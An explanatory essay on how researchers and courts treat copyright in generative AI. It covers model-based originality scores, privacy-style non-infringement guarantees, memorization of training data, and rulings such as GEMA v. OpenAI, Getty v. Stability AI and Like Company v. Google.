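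GPT-2's failure to complete "play it by ear" shows the opposite error. The phrase is an old cliché, yet a score based on GPT-2's probabilities would make it look more original than "put words in someone's mouth". Because the score depends on the model as well as the phrase, each side in a lawsuit could look for a model that favoured it. Similarly, if a training set contains few works from a region, that region's traditional patterns will look original, and someone could claim thick protection for a design that local artists have shared for generations. The group again proposes better data, but somebody would have to decide which works represent a culture, and that decision could be as contested as the originality of the work.

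### Measuring distance from the ordinary

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, cite the Tel Aviv work but measure originality differently. They choose a prompt that describes the general kind of thing a work shows, generate many images from it, and calculate how far the work is from them on average:

originality of *c*, given prompt *x* = (1/*n*) × [*d*(*c*, *y*₁) + … + *d*(*c*, *yₙ*)]

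Here *c* is the work, *y*₁ to *yₙ* are the generated images, and *d* measures how different two images are. Mickey Mouse, for example, should score highly when compared with images generated from the prompt "a mouse".

The two methods could give different results for famous characters. If Stable Diffusion can draw Nintendo's Mario from one token, textual inversion will class him as generic. Chiba-Okabe and Su instead compared Mario with sets of 40 images that SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, generated from the prompt "a mustachioed character". He scored well above the typical output. Their result is closer to how courts treat such characters. They cite a 2015 ruling that protected the Batmobile, already very famous, because of the features that distinguish it from an ordinary car.

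They report that for the prompt "an Italian plumber", SDXL produced so many figures resembling Mario that Mario scored as less original than the typical output. A famous work can therefore distort their baseline as well, and the parties to a lawsuit would argue over the prompt. The measure works better as a safety filter, which doesn't need an exact score. Chiba-Okabe and Su had a system generate several images from reworded prompts and keep the least original one. When they entered the names of 50 copyrighted characters, SDXL drew about 41 of them without any safeguard, 1.3 on average with an existing method of rewriting prompts, and 0.3 with theirs.

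### Newer models

GPT-2 was released in 2019 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2022, and no published study seems to have rerun the token test on newer models. Later research has mostly addressed other questions. *CopyJudge* (2025) scores how similar two images are, using Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and another generator of that period. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) examines whether generators copy their training images. It flagged none of Stable Diffusion's pictures as suspiciously close to a human painting. It flagged 0.28 per cent of the pictures from Latent Diffusion, a related model, but even those showed different subjects from the paintings. Neither study measures how original an existing work is.

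A newer language model would probably complete "play it by ear", but better models could also make the token test harder to interpret. Haviv and colleagues found that a model trained only on blue squares and red circles could not draw a blue circle. When they trained a model on 60 kinds of shape, it reliably drew a kind they had left out. If stronger models need fewer tokens for pictures they were never trained on, a work's originality score could fall with each new model even if no other artist had used the work's expression.

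## Why privacy and memorization tests do not settle infringement, 2023 to 2026

Before they began to score originality, Hacohen and Elkin-Koren criticised another attempt to bring mathematics into copyright. Several computer scientists hoped to adapt guarantees from privacy research to prove that a model's outputs would not infringe. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, first posted in 2023, that these guarantees restrict much that the law allows and miss some of what it forbids. Two co-authors, Roi Livni and the Technion mathematician Shay Moran, had helped start this line of work in 2020.

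### A guarantee taken from privacy research

Someone accused of plagiarism can answer that she never saw the original. A developer who trained a model on the original does not have that defense, but might show that the model would have behaved almost the same without it.

Differential privacy makes this idea precise. It was devised to protect people whose records are in a dataset. Let *A* be a training procedure, and let *S* and *S*′ be two datasets that differ in one item. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters α and β, if for every event *E*

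P(*A*(*S*) ∈ *E*) ≤ *e*ᵅ × P(*A*(*S*′) ∈ *E*) + β

and the same holds with *S* and *S*′ exchanged. When α and β are small, no single item has much effect on the model. Suppose the item is a song and *E* is the event that the model copies it. A model trained without the song would almost never copy it, so a model trained with it will almost never do so either.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a looser condition, near access-freeness, which restricts only what a model produces. For each protected work there is a "safe" model *q*, trained without that work. In its strictest version, a model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every protected work, every prompt *x* and every output *y*,

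*p*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2ᵏ × *q*(*y*|*x*)

The weights of such a model could contain its entire training set, as long as its outputs did not give this away.

To build one, Vyas and colleagues split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, then train a model on each half. In one of their examples, each half contains one protected text, and each model prints its own text half the time. Otherwise the two models behave identically. The researchers combine them by giving every output the lower of its two probabilities. Both texts then have a probability of zero, because the model that wasn't trained on a text never prints it. The remaining probabilities add up to 1/2, so the researchers double them to make the total 1. The combined model is therefore at most twice as likely as a safe model to produce any given output, so *k* = 1. If a safe model had a one-in-a-billion chance of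 producing a protected text by accident, the combined model's chance would be at most two in a billion.

The protection weakens quickly as *k* grows. At *k* = 10 the multiplier is 1,024. An increase of that size hardly matters for a long passage that a safe model would practically never produce, but it leaves no protection for a phrase that a safe model would produce one time in a thousand.

Vyas and colleagues say that their guarantee cannot rule out infringement in every setting. It concerns a model's outputs, and they do not address whether training is fair use. They consider the guarantee stronger than what the law requires of a defendant, but leave open whether courts would accept it.

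### Too strict and too lax

Elkin-Koren and colleagues object first to that extra strength. Copyright law is meant to let later authors use the facts, ideas and methods in earlier works, and anything whose copyright has expired. In *Nash v. CBS*, a US court let a television programme draw on an author's theory about the supposed death of the gangster John Dillinger. A model that had learned the theory only from that author's books could fail the test by repeating it, because a model trained without the books would hardly ever produce it.

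Vyas and colleagues have a partial answer, since *k* allows some influence. A bare fact contains few bits of information and a chapter contains thousands, so a *k* between the two could permit the fact and block the chapter. Parody is harder to accommodate. The rap group 2 Live Crew took a good deal of the words and sound of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the US Supreme Court held that a commercial parody of this kind can be fair use. A *k* large enough to permit such a parody might also permit plain copying of the same length.

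Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that training a song's safe model on the song, so that it can produce lawful parodies, is not enough to let the final model produce them. The final model has to stay close to the safe models for all protected works at once. If the safe model for an unrelated novel was not trained on the song, it will almost never produce the parody, so the formula requires that the final model almost never produce it either. The final model can therefore make use of the song only if every safe model is trained on it.

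Their example of the test being too lax comes from *Warhol v. Goldsmith*. Suppose a developer trains a model on Warhol's portraits of Prince but leaves out Goldsmith's photograph. The model may pick up Goldsmith's protected expression from the portraits and reproduce it, which could infringe her copyright even if the portraits were fair use. But the safe model for her photograph has also learned from the portraits, so the two models behave alike and the test detects nothing. Music cases often involve this kind of indirect access. Claimants usually show that the defendant heard a recording, and need not show that anyone read the sheet music.

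Vyas and colleagues partly foresaw the problem. They advise developers to group works that share protected content, such as by subject matter or author, and to leave out the whole group when training the safe model. Grouping by author would not connect Warhol with Goldsmith, and although grouping by content might, someone would first have to decide which pictures contain Goldsmith's expression, which is much of what a court has to decide. They also suggest training the safe model only on works older than the one it protects. This would exclude Warhol's portraits, but also every later work that borrowed lawfully from the photograph, making the test even stricter.

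A careful developer could therefore make the test less lax by choosing better safe models. Its strictness is harder to fix, because the formula contains only probabilities, which do not distinguish a borrowed fact from a borrowed melody. Elkin-Koren and colleagues concluded that such methods could help courts measure originality, an approach the group later tried, but could not determine whether a work infringes.

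### Copying in training

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, a preprint dated 10 February 2026, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues including Hacohen, Livni and Moran similarly argue against treating memorization as proof of infringement. They distinguish between copying during training, in the model itself and in the output.

Developers copy works into digital files before training a model, so a claim about training does not depend on memorization. Haviv and colleagues think US courts will probably treat this copying as fair use, and cite *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held in that case that training the Claude models on books and scanning print books Anthropic had bought were both fair use. The paper reports these holdings but omits Alsup's ruling that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's downloading of millions of pirated books for a permanent library.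 The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use, but mainly because the plaintiffs lacked adequate evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He expected that authors with better evidence would often win. The paper omits this ruling, which makes American law look more settled than it is. The omission doesn't weaken the paper's main argument, because both judges considered matters that no memorization test measures, namely the source of the copies and the harm to the market.

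European Union law has no general fair use rule, but it has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. Courts and their advisers disagree about whether the exception covers training. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music collecting society sued over song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court held that the exception covers the copies a developer makes when assembling the data but not those made during training, according to headnotes in the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern (2025).

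Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, takes the opposite view in *Like Company v. Google*, the first generative AI case to reach that court. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) would generally allow training under the exception, but he considers the training questions hypothetical in this case and warns that some of his views on them are provisional.

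### Whether a model is a copy

A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025) that a model can be a copy of a work before anybody prompts it. By their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that data can be reconstructed from the model. US law defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a form people can perceive or reproduce, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A disk holding the model's weights seems to fit that definition. If it does, a company that distributes the model may infringe even if no user ever obtains the work.

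Haviv and colleagues reply that the usual evidence does not show this. Researchers establish memorization by extraction, which means prompting a model in ways meant to bring out training material and comparing the results with the originals, and they often know a good deal about those originals beforehand. PDF software opens any ordinary file in the same way, without needing such information. An encrypted PDF whose key nobody holds contains just as much information as an ordinary one, but is arguably not a copy, since nobody can read it. Haviv and colleagues therefore ask how a work can be retrieved and how much the person retrieving it must contribute.

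They add that some retention may be unavoidable. Mathematical studies have found learning problems that no model can solve without keeping information about its training data. These proofs generally cannot show whether that information is protected expression or something anyone may use.

The comparison with encryption fits a text that a model reproduces only after elaborate prompting much better than one it reproduces on request, which any user can obtain. Haviv and colleagues accept that some models contain copies. A nearest-neighbour program, for instance, contains its training data because it classifies new items by comparing them with stored examples. Whether a model is a copy would then depend on the work in question and how easily users can extract that work.

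Near access-freeness fails as a test of infringement, but it can help distinguish text a model memorized from text supplied in the prompt. Researchers could give the same prompt to a model trained on the work and to one that was not. Vyas and colleagues discuss the extreme case of a prompt that contains a whole text and asks the model to print it. Both models would do so, and the comparison would not show whether the first had memorized the text. If only the model trained on the work can continue it at length from a short prompt, the continuation must have come from training.

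Haviv and colleagues also stress the user's role. In the *Cablevision* case, a US appeals court held that a cable company's subscribers, not the company, made the copies when they chose programmes to record on its servers. On this reasoning, a person who goes to some effort to extract a text from a model may be the one copying it. But the case was about who made the recordings, which were copies regardless, and the developer, not the user, puts a work into a model's weights through training. For works that are easy to extract, Cooper and Grimmelmann have the better argument. A US court that accepted it would still have to decide whether keeping such a copy was fair use.

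The Munich court reached much the same conclusion under German law in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. According to the headnotes of the published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorization by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. Memorization is then a reproduction, because the model holds the work in physical form and people can perceive it indirectly. Relying on simple prompts largely answers the objection that extraction takes special knowledge.

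Haviv and colleagues list *GEMA v OpenAI* as a pending case from 2024, although they also discuss the decision. GEMA filed its claim on 13 November 2024, according to CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2026), and the court ruled on 11 November 2025, three months before the preprint. A law-firm tracker, HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the ruling covers the lyrics of only nine songs.

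In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Atilla-Aydın (2025) criticises the court for treating an incidental effect of training as an infringing reproduction. She thinks this stretches the term "reproduction" far beyond its purpose. However, EU law defines the reproduction right very broadly, to include indirect and temporary copies "by any means and in any form". If a developer did not want a copy, that may be a reason to widen the exceptions, but it does not show that there is no copy.

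The same Munich court went further in a case GEMA brought against Suno, an AI music company. It ordered Suno to pay damages, Rath reported on 31 July in *Klage der Gema* (2026). The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but are still copies, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). It also applied American fair use law to training done in the United States, and still found infringement. Suno had obtained the songs by circumventing YouTube's download restrictions.

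An English court had decided the other way in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. On 4 November 2025, the High Court held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store or reproduce them. (Haviv and colleagues instead give the date of a preliminary ruling from January 2025.) The Freelance says the Suno ruling directly contradicts this one, but the arguments differed. Getty argued that copying during training was enough to make the finished model an infringing copy, even if the model did not retain its pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that any had taken place in Britain. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

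### Copying in the output

Haviv and colleagues would judge the risk of infringement mainly by what a model produces. Measuring memorization can overstate or understate that risk. A model may memorize things that copyright does not protect, such as telephone numbers or, arguably, the standard mannequin in online pictures of T-shirts. An image generator can also draw a recognisable Super Mario in a pose and setting that match no training image. The drawing may still infringe because a well-developed character has thick protection, but a search for near-identical images would miss it.

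The paper accepts that popularity alone does not end a character's protection. But it still relies on the premise behind the group's originality scores, that ease of reproduction is a sign of generic expression, so the same objection about famous characters applies.

Haviv and colleagues propose evaluating an output by asking whether it is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal or non-literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original. The first two questions follow copyright law closely. Persistence is better evidence of how often a model will produce problematic outputs than of whether a given output infringes, since a single copy can be enough. Near access-freeness is an attempt to answer the fourth question with a number, and that question raises the Warhol problem again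 because "without access" has to exclude access through other people's versions.

Haviv and colleagues write that no court had yet ruled decisively on infringing outputs. This fits the American cases they cite. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege infringing outputs, and in *Kadrey* even prompts designed to extract text produced no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. But it does not fit *GEMA v. OpenAI*, in which the court held OpenAI liable for outputs as well. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern, responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an infringing output, but not when the prompt is simple. The court thus gave the user's conduct some of the weight Haviv and colleagues ask for, but still ruled against the developer.

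*Like Company v. Google* concerns outputs that do not require memorization, because the Gemini chatbot can fetch a news article from the web while answering a question. The claimant, a Hungarian website operator, relies on a special EU right for press publishers and does not claim copyright in its articles. Under Advocate General Szpunar's opinion of 3 November 2026, anyone could repeat the facts in an article. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers two factors relevant to whether an answer infringes the reproduction right. One is whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall. The other is whether the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider would be responsible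 if such reuse were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

This comes close to the output-based approach that Haviv and colleagues recommend, though it also considers the source of the article and the answer's effect on readers. The claimant's example would probably fail. Its article reported that a Hungarian singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to Rijo (2026), *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Gemini's summary described a pool 25 metres long and critics worried about the animals' welfare, neither of which was in the article. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the court, whose judges began deliberating after he delivered it.
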